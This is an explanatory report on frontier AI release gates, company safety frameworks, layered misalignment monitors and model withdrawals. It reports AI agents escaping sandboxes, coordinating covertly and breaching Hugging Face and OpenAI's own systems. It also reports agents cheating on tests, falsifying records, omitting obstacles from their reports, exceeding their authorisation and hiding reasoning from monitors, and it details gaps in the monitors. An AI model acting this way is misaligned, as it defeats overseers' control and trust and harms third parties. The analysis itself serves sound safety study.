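On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described the path from training to public use as three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. To move on to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. The account in 日本時事新聞 allows a comparison of the stages:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks on the way in |
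|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A sealed environment with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring | Attacks on the isolation by OpenAI's strongest models |
| Internal deployment | The internet, the company's messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model, with replays of past work |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect to it | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact | More safety tests, automated attacks, a published system card and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

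With each step, OpenAI relies less on isolating the model and has to trust it more. In the research stage, OpenAI accepts that alignment alone isn't yet reliable enough to prevent harm. By the time employees can use the model on internal systems, alignment has to be reliable enough to be one of the main protections. The safety review between those stages is therefore probably the most important, because a mistake there could give an untrustworthy model access to the code that runs OpenAI's own safeguards.

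Internal use also provides evidence for deciding whether to release a model publicly. Before a public release, OpenAI reviews the alerts its monitors raised during internal use and looks for changes in the model's behaviour. This is better evidence than a contrived test because employees were using the model for real work. It can't show how the model responds to a determined criminal, so OpenAI also uses automated attacks and outside testers.

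According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage, and OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence isn't good enough. OpenAI has not published a numerical threshold that outsiders could use to determine when it must do so.

### Who decides at each company

At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, to make sure it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These are real limits, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. In August 2026, the company began rewriting its safety rules,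 according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

An Anthropic executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2025 versions of the policy, this officer and the chief executive made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. The company had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model, but it dropped that pledge in a new version of the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

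The change weakens the gate when rivals are close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful one takes the lead. But if every developer reasons this way, none will pause in a close race, whatever their test results.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches one needs a safety case before external launch, and the company's governance bodies judge whether the case is adequate. The company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research. Requiring a written case is a good rule because it makes someone state the argument for release before the decision. But at all three companies, the people judging the evidence work for the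 company that wants to sell the model.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

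Companies often scored lowest on what a good gate needs. None scored above 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most scored near zero for plans to identify unanticipated risks. Their measures against loss of control were mostly descriptions of research they hoped to do. On pausing development, most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider", often without making clear who would make the final decision.

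Governance had the biggest gap between what companies did and what their peers had shown to be possible, with a median score of 20 per cent and a best combined score of 75 per cent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. Companies could copy much of this governance from other industries without waiting for new research.

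The assessment measures only what companies promise. A company could follow a vague policy carefully or ignore a detailed one. Stelling and colleagues also accept that their scoring involves judgement. The scores predate the changes of 2026. Anthropic earned its 34 per cent before it dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI's score doesn't reflect the reviews it introduced after the Hugging Face breach. However, the study had already found commitments that weakened between versions without a clear explanation, so Anthropic's later change looks less like an exception.

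### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI still sold the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, as the price comparison in its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* shows.

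OpenAI's stated reason was the model's conduct, not a dangerous level of ability. It had already released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical cyber rating, so the rating alone didn't rule out a release. Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, though its policy didn't require this. In both cases, people at the company chose to be more careful than the published thresholds seemed to require.

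OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and, in its system card, rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. It was also the first model OpenAI released externally with a High rating for AI self-improvement. The company responded with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, including closer monitoring for misaligned behaviour. It planned to give only separately approved members of Daybreak Red the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests.

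The system card leaves it unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra had fully overcome the faults that led OpenAI to hold back its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. One of those faults was poor reporting to users. According to the passages thezvi quotes, the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those of agents at work, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

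GPT-6.2 Astra may report its work far better than GPT-6.1 Astra did, since the quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may also have judged that the new safeguards made up for the difference. But the company hadn't published the score that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to reach, so nobody outside can tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard or a lower one. thezvi argues that similar scores amount to a decline, because more capable models face harder situations and may mislead their testers more. Announcing a fixed standard before the tests would have made this dispute much easier to settle.

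### What the law can block

Both the European Union and California now attach legal duties to company safety frameworks. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. A developer doesn't need the office's approval before it releases a model, but once there are grounds for concern, the European Commission can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can impose fines. Such an order could work quickly for a hosted model, but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

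California requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage the risks of internal use. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, more than a million times that maximum fine. The law may also reward vagueness, because a company that says only that it "may consider" pausing can hardly break its commitment, unlike one that promises to pause at a stated threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also places duties on frontier developers but doesn't require them to get state approval before a release.

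These laws still make it harder for a company to abandon its commitments quietly, and they give prosecutors something to compare its conduct with. But a fine or a lawsuit usually comes after the harm. California sued OpenAI in November, four months after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face.

Governments can stop a release. The US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all customers for almost three weeks. That was far stronger than a $1 million fine, but Anthropic had no published standard of evidence to meet beforehand. A good legal gate would combine the power of that order with a test that developers know in advance. OpenAI has proposed requiring companies to prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit, though InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not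 specify who would enforce this.

### What outside assessors can block

In November, OpenAI admitted four outside groups to work inside the company, though they apparently can't stop a release. They signed their agreements the day before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so this work could hardly have informed the decision to release it. Their first assessments concern training and internal use, and OpenAI intends them to complement its safety cases.

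Apollo Research's work at OpenAI shows how an assessor could still influence a release decision. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months at the company. They will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. A safety case that relies on monitoring needs that reasoning to reveal subversion. If Apollo publishes a negative finding, OpenAI can still release the model, but it will have to explain why its safety case holds.

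OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Critics consider this access too narrow. In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is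 not on an approved list. The company replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The restrictions on assessors' conversations with employees may matter more than those on their access to models. An assessor with a copy of the model can repeat OpenAI's tests, but an employee can tell them which tests the company decided not to run, or which result worried the team before a launch.

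## Monitoring a released model and withdrawing it

A developer that has released a model too soon can still limit the damage if it notices the problem and can withdraw the model. To notice the problem, it depends on monitoring, which means watching a system in use so that someone can step in.

### What a monitor can watch

The developer of the refund agent could monitor five things. The first is the user's request, which is innocent in this case. The second is the agent's written reasoning, which might include a plan to claim that the parcel never came. The third is the agent's action, which here is the message to the shop. The fourth is its internal activity, the numbers that pass between the model's layers, which may contain signs of deception that a trained classifier can detect. The fifth is activity across accounts, which might show hundreds of agents reporting lost parcels in the same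 week.

Requests are useful against careless criminals but useless against an agent that lies for an honest user. Actions are the hardest to disguise, since the false message has to reach the shop to work, but by then it may be too late to stop it. What the developer can see also depends on how people get access to the model:

| Form of access | What the developer can see | What others can see |
|---|---|---|
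| Chat service | All five | Users see their own conversations |
| API | All five for traffic that passes through it, but often not who the end users are or what the customer's software did next | The customer sees its own users and tools, but usually not the full reasoning or the internal activity |
| API with zero data retention | The same while a request is running, but little or nothing afterwards | The customer sees whatever it records itself |
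| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Whoever runs the copy can see everything, if they choose to look |

Most monitors check for faults that somebody has already thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method for finding faults nobody anticipated. A reasoning model reads users' responses to a released model and infers from their reactions what went wrong. This should work well for faults that annoy people, but it can't find a lie that the user never discovers.

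### The base-rate problem

Suppose a service handles a billion sessions a day, and one in a million is harmful. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of the 1,000 harmful sessions raises 950 true alarms. If it also flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless sessions, it raises about a million false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real, although the monitor classifies 99.9 per cent of sessions correctly.

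If a person needs five minutes to check an alarm, the developer needs more than 10,000 reviewers working eight hours a day. Each would check 96 alarms a day and find a real one about once every eleven days, and few people stay alert when real alarms are that rare.

A second check of the same quality, run only on the flagged sessions, removes nearly all the false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. It confirms 95 per cent of the true alarms and 0.1 per cent of the false ones, which leaves about 900 true and 1,000 false. Nearly half of the remaining alarms are real, and 20 reviewers can handle them. However, the two checks together miss almost 100 harmful sessions a day, up from 50. Because the second check runs on so few sessions, it adds only about 10 per cent to the cost of monitoring even if it costs 100 times as much per session as the first.

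The assumption that the two monitors make errors independently is doubtful. Both read the same text, and their developers may have trained them on similar examples. Both will probably flag a pharmacist who asks about lethal doses. Suppose 1 per cent of the first monitor's false alarms come from sessions like hers, and the second monitor always flags those sessions too. They add 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 13 is real. Attacks that evade both monitors are a separate problem, and adding more monitors of the same kind won't reveal them.

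Monitors that use different evidence are more likely to make different mistakes, as Cunningham and colleagues found when they combined a probe of internal activity with a classifier that reads text. A developer can also look for repeated alarms. If each harmless session has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, an honest user with ten sessions has about a one in eight million chance of triggering three or more. Among 100 million such users, about twelve would do so. But the pharmacist asks about lethal doses every week, so she would be flagged far more often than this calculation predicts, and a developer that banned accounts after three alarms would ban her.

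The right response to an alarm depends on how likely it is to be real. If only one alarm in a thousand is real, a developer can reasonably ask the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it, but would need much better evidence to close the user's account.

### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI's first monitors for its own coding agents were simpler than this. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that in March 2026, one of the company's models reviewed each session after it ended and sent suspicious cases to people. These reviews came too late to stop anything the agent had done. Diario TI reports that the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour were also not active in the internal cybersecurity tests from which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

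OpenAI then expanded the system, which it described in a post on 29 October. Cheap checks read everything and pass what they flag to more expensive ones:

1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers, read the model's internal activity at every token. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, its reasoning and its use of tools.
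3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records, then decides whether to alert a person.

The fourth layer best addresses the problem of independence, because a network log doesn't depend on what the model wrote about itself.

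The probes may miss a kind of misconduct that nobody has seen before, so OpenAI also sends the reviewer model a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the probes didn't flag. If a new kind of misconduct happened in 60 separate pieces of unflagged traffic, the sample would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If it happened only once, the sample would miss it 19 times out of 20.

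By OpenAI's account, the monitoring system covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every use of tools by models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers all internal use of Codex and most work with somewhat weaker models. The most urgent alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it covers.

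To test the new system, OpenAI ran it on the recorded activity of July's agents. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after they left their closed environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to step in. But OpenAI had studied this incident before it expanded the monitors, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar one. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the result.

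The alert in September is better evidence, because it came during a real incident that OpenAI hadn't seen before. Within 15 minutes, the monitors caught a model that had got past its internet restrictions, although staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October without internet access, so it didn't rely on better monitoring alone.

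False alarms limit the system in practice, much as expected from the arithmetic. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at any hour. Alerts from most other work wait for office hours, and OpenAI has switched off alerts to staff for internal Codex traffic. A monitor can therefore flag something at midnight that nobody sees until morning. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

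Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, tested the older version of the system. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that the system was set up to read only about 75 to 94 per cent of what internal agents did with GPT-5.5 and stronger models. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of the misconduct in the traffic it reads would catch 71 to 89 per cent of all misconduct, if misconduct is equally common in the traffic it doesn't read. It may be more common there, since an agent trying to avoid monitoring would look for gaps. The researchers found several such weaknesses, and METR has not verified OpenAI's repairs.

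OpenAI has not published detection or false alarm rates for the new system, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation above with real figures. It reports only that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors built on two other GPT-5.6 models, partly because the company had written the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind.

### Watching customers' agents

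A version of the system also monitors customers' agents when they use tools with models rated Critical for cybersecurity. It checks whether the agent has interpreted its instructions correctly, for example before it deletes something or sends sensitive data. It can stop the conversation, and a business can arrange to receive alerts, but unlike the internal version, it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. This is sensible at the scale of a public service, and the business can better judge whether it wanted the agent to take that action.

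The protection is still weaker than the internal kind. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that the monitor runs alongside the agent and may identify a problem only after the action is complete. Stopping the conversation doesn't undo the action. The monitor can also stop only conversations that it can track from one request to the next. For other requests through the same interface, it can send an alert but not intervene. It doesn't cover a second interface, Chat Completions, though other safety checks apply there. A company might choose between these options for reasons of cost or habit without realising that the choice also affects how closely its agents are monitored.

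Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests in advance and later analyses patterns of misuse. It also relies on outsiders to report what its monitors miss. When it brought Fable 5 back in July, it opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks and announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its proposed severity scale rates a jailbreak by what it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids, Anthropic promises to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Such ratings help a small team decide which of many real alarms to deal with first.

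### When written reasoning reveals less

Monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect bad conduct from a model's visible reasoning and actions, has been falling. GPT-6 Astra's system card, quoted by Gizmodo, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The UK AI Security Institute tested the model separately and also found its reasoning more opaque than that of its predecessors, according to The Stack.

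A more capable model needs to write less down. Transformer reports that Astra could solve, without writing any steps, maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. If a model can work out a plan internally, the plan doesn't have to appear in its text. Astra also has more control over what it writes, and the institute found signs that it used this control more when it suspected that someone was watching.

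Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of bad conduct when the model's reasoning reveals it, and 40 per cent from the actions alone. If the reasoning reveals bad conduct nine times in ten, the monitor catches 89.5 per cent overall. If the reasoning reveals it only six times in ten, the monitor catches 73 per cent, and the share it misses rises from 10.5 to 27 per cent. The developer would see fewer alarms and could easily conclude that the model was behaving better.

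Training can make this worse. If a developer lowers a model's reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to leave the evidence out of its reasoning and continue the misconduct. OpenAI saw this happen in earlier research. It now leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training example, and keeps the example in the training run. Some misconduct that the monitor has caught may therefore go unpunished. OpenAI accepts this to keep the reasoning informative for longer, which seems right as long as other parts of training discourage the same conduct.

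Probes of internal activity are less exposed to this problem, since they don't rely on what the model writes. But a probe only detects patterns similar to those it was trained on, and OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

### Privacy

When a false alarm reaches a reviewer, a stranger reads an innocent person's conversation. In the base-rate example, a single monitor would expose about a million such conversations a day. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and they may stop doing so if they expect someone else to read what they write. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* reports that when ChatGPT detects a risk of physical harm to other people, the conversation can go to a human reviewer and then to the police.

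Layered checks improve privacy as well as accuracy, because machines check most conversations without a person ever reading them. A developer can also compromise by limiting how long it keeps records, as Anthropic did with its 30-day retention period for business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Some businesses, such as law firms and hospitals, want the developer to keep none of their data. Under zero data retention, a monitor can still check a request as it passes, but the developer has no history to compare it with and can't replay the session after an incident. OpenAI honours these agreements when it monitors customers' agents, and an alert about such a request may come without a reason. The customer then has to work out what happened from its own records, if it kept any.

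Encryption usually does little to prevent monitoring, because it protects a request on its way to the developer, but an ordinary model needs readable text to work on. For more privacy, a developer can run the model inside sealed hardware that its own staff can't look into. A monitor could run inside the same hardware and send out only an alarm, but reviewers would have to act on the alarm without reading the conversation that triggered it.

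A business that runs a model on its own computers has the most privacy, but only that business can monitor the model. A bank with a security department may do this well, while a small firm that installed an open model to save money probably won't do it at all.

### Corrections short of shutdown

A developer that finds a serious fault doesn't have to choose between ignoring it and switching the model off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list five kinds of measure:

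- restricting particular users, by blocking some or by keeping access only for an approved list;
- limiting how often people can use the model;
- removing or filtering abilities, for example by taking away its power to act on its own;
- banning particular uses, such as those where an error could kill someone;
- shutting the model down, which can mean anything from taking it off the market to destroying the weights.

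A hypothetical example of the milder measures involves a company that raises the number of prompts its customers may send per hour. The higher limit makes agents practical for the first time, and some of them take part in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. Nobody had altered the model's weights, so tests of the model alone before release would probably not have revealed this risk.

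O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages adapted from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Companies are most tempted to skip preparation, which includes deciding what evidence triggers which measure and who has the authority to order it. They also need to arrange substitutes for customers who can't do without the model and write contracts that allow the developer to restrict the model. Before an emergency, the company has to decide which measures need judgement and which should start automatically because the harm would spread before people could meet.

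### Two withdrawals

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. Two days after the rollout, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said that its tests and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

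A monitor that judges one session at a time would probably have missed this fault, because a single flattering answer looks harmless. The fault became obvious when thousands of people compared their conversations in public. The withdrawal was easy because OpenAI still had the old version, which did the same job, and customers had used the new one for only a few days.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a full shutdown, prompted by a fault that may not have been serious. In one case in the Amazon report that led to the government's order, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the fault was not serious, but the government lifted the order on 30 June, after the company blocked the method.

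The government had barred only foreign nationals, which is the first kind of measure in the list. The ban turned into a shutdown for everyone because Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly enough. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that the suspension lasted 19 days and affected every customer in the world. Anthropic's own services came back on 1 July, but customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms had to wait longer. A working system of identity checks might have spared most American customers the interruption.

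The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted frontier model worldwide on the day it is told to. But Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and its customers could go back to the models they had used the week before.

### What a recall costs

Earlier withdrawals were quick because little had been built on the models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days. They worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model once it is part of thousands of other products. In some industries, they write, a sudden shutdown could itself cause deaths or serious economic damage.

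A simple rule shows how dependence changes the decision. Let p be the probability that a suspected fault is real, H the harm it would do if it is, and C the cost of a recall that prevents all of that harm. The recall is worth it if

p × H > C, or p > C/H

Suppose H is 50 and, in the first week after release, C is 1. A 2 per cent chance that the fault is real is then enough to justify a recall. Two years later, when hospitals and banks rely on the model, C might be 20, and the chance would have to be at least 40 per cent. A warning just strong enough to justify a recall in the first week would no longer do so, although the possible harm hasn't changed. If wider use also raises H, the required probability rises more slowly. Much of the loss from a recall falls on the developer's own customers, while much of the harm from the fault may fall on strangers, so a company that gives less weight to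 other people's losses than to its own will wait too long.

Dependence can also be personal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, including some who were deeply attached to the old model. In response, the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

Developers can keep C low by maintaining an older model as a substitute, as Anthropic does when it sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and by requiring critical customers to practise switching to it. This works only if the substitute doesn't share the fault. A jailbreak that works on a company's new model may also work on its old one and on its competitors' models, so the safe substitute might be human staff instead of another model. Competition raises the cost again, because customers who have to switch may not come back. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators or industry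 standards may have to make cautious shutdowns less costly for companies.

### Why open weights rule out a recall

None of the five measures works on a model that people have downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". OpenAI accepted this when it published two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Weedon (2025) notes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that the company gave up its ability to enforce safeguards or revoke access if the models caused harm.

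Some users benefit from a model that can't be recalled. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can't lose it overnight because of a government order, as Fable 5's customers did. For a model with modest abilities, that reliability may well matter more than being able to recall it.

When a dangerous model can't be recalled, it may also harm other developers. In a second hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, someone leaks the weights of a powerful model, and attackers use it to find ways past the filters of a different company's hosted model. That company can't patch its filters fast enough. It considers limiting access to approved customers but decides that the attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws its model from everyone while the leaked one stays in circulation.

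## Strong models kept inside the company

A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to release can keep it for its own use. It may seem obvious that the model is then under control, but that depends on four assumptions:

- The model can't reach anything outside the company.
- The staff use it safely.
- Its weights stay secret.
- The people who hold it won't abuse what it can do.

Withholding a model works well against misuse by outsiders, such as scammers, because they can't access it. It does much less to prevent misaligned behavior, because the research agents a company uses internally can also exceed their instructions.

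### The July breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, but the agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what its agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they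 ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Agents then targeted OpenAI's own network and gained full control of one of its research clusters on 19 July.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's first alert about unusual activity in its own systems came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in. OpenAI connected this activity to the attack on 20 July and announced the connection the next day.

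OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An agent left a message for other agents during a training run on 12 May, and another agent reached the internet on 26 May. One team saw both kinds of behaviour that month, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant it was. They had the affected software rebuilt and then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

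OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly, required monitoring of tests like these, and set clearer rules about who can stop a run. It also quarantined the research model's weights.

### Faulty tests and faulty conduct

The tests were badly set up. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given a task that was unintentionally impossible.

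OpenAI had also left out protections that its customers' agents have. When it later tested a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A model in the laboratory can therefore be more dangerous than the same model sold to customers. But some risk would have remained even with the usual protections. If 5 per cent of agents tried to break in without them and 0.05 per cent did so with them, a test with 20,000 agents would still include ten that tried.

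Many agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" on the message board. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part, so the set-up did not make the attack inevitable.

OpenAI's training had probably encouraged this conduct. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and ways to cheat, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the behaviour. Better tests would probably have prevented this breach, but a model that has learned to look for workarounds when it gets stuck may do so again on the next hard task. OpenAI now also trains its models to report broken tasks or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

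The two accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI puts most weight on attempts to look up solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to check how they got their answers. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

Some details remain uncertain because Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of the record in about 7 per cent of those transcripts.

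### September, and Anthropic's disclosures

The September incident was much smaller. On 20 September, a research model in training at OpenAI used a network misconfiguration to get limited access to the internet. The Insider reports that it contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors soon caught it, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The misconfiguration was OpenAI's mistake, but the model had to find and exploit it. This happened two months after the July attack had led the company to strengthen its isolation.

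On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also caused breaches. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

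How far these breaches count as misaligned conduct depends on whether the models could tell that their targets were real. If a model attacks what it believes is a practice target, it is doing what its testers asked, and the fault lies mostly with the set-up. If it has good evidence that the target is real and attacks anyway, its conduct is at fault too. Anthropic has since tightened its rules for evaluations and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame (2026).

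eWeek reports that Meta has also disclosed that its models accessed real organisations during evaluations. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents as agents become more capable.

### What honest staff can set off

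Training without internet access makes it more plausible that OpenAI's models can't reach anything outside, but that isolation ends when employees start using a model for their own work. Safety then also depends on what they ask it to do.

In July, OpenAI described a test in which a model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The public instructions for the task said to post them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also used the method in an entry and credited the OpenAI post.

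That leak was harmless, but a dangerous discovery could spread just as quickly. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff not to use the company's models on maths problems whose solutions could break encryption, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*. He reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". OpenAI has not confirmed the report.

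The same day, Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, one of the areas Chen reportedly wanted his researchers to avoid. Anthropic had used unreleased Claude models to find the results, which it said had no practical consequences for today's security systems. Both companies may have been right about their own work, but each decided for itself what its staff could safely ask a model that hardly anyone outside the company could examine.

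### Keeping the weights secret

A thief who copies a withheld model's weights can run the model anywhere, and the developer cannot recall the copy, just as it could not recall weights it had published. Weights are more valuable to thieves the further the model surpasses those on sale. In July, OpenAI's own agents reached credentials for its cloud systems. Nothing in the company's account suggests that weights left the company, and it has since tightened access to its weights.

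Even perfect secrecy only delays the spread of a model's abilities. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A developer that withholds a model should therefore decide how to use the delay, for example by repairing the flaws that the model can find.

### Models that may never be released

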